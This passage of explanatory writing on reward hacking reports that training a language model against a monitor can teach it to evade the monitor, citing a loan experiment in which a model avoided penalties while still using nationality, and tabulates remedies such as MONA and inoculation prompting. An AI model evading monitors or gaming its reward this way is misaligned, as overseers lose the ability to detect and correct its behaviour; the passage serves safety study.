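Developers can repair only the faults they notice, which is the main limit. Farquhar and colleagues warn that adding a monitor to the reward can make faults harder to notice, because training may teach the model to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. In the loan experiment, the model with ordinary training avoided almost all the monitor's penalties while still using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. A developer who finds a new kind of cheating should therefore fix the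 task or the grader where possible, and keep at least one monitor out of the reward.

### Which gap each remedy addresses

The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections. A penalty for straying from a reference policy can address either gap, since the proxy can be either a local signal standing in for G or G itself standing in for U.

| Remedy | Gap addressed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
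| Difference rewards | Local | Pass on every error in G |
| Gated partial rewards | Local, if G is correctness | Little guidance when correct answers are rare |
| Freezing a partner | Local, where the partner would game its own reward | The other component can still exploit it |
| Sharing parameters | Unproven for either | One role's training can change its judge |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Both | Also discourages unusual good behaviour |
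| MONA | Specification, for gaming over several steps | Can't reward good plans the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Inoculation prompting | Neither; limits what the model learns from gaming | Misbehaviour can return with similar prompts |
| Repairing tasks and graders | Specification | Covers only the faults developers find |
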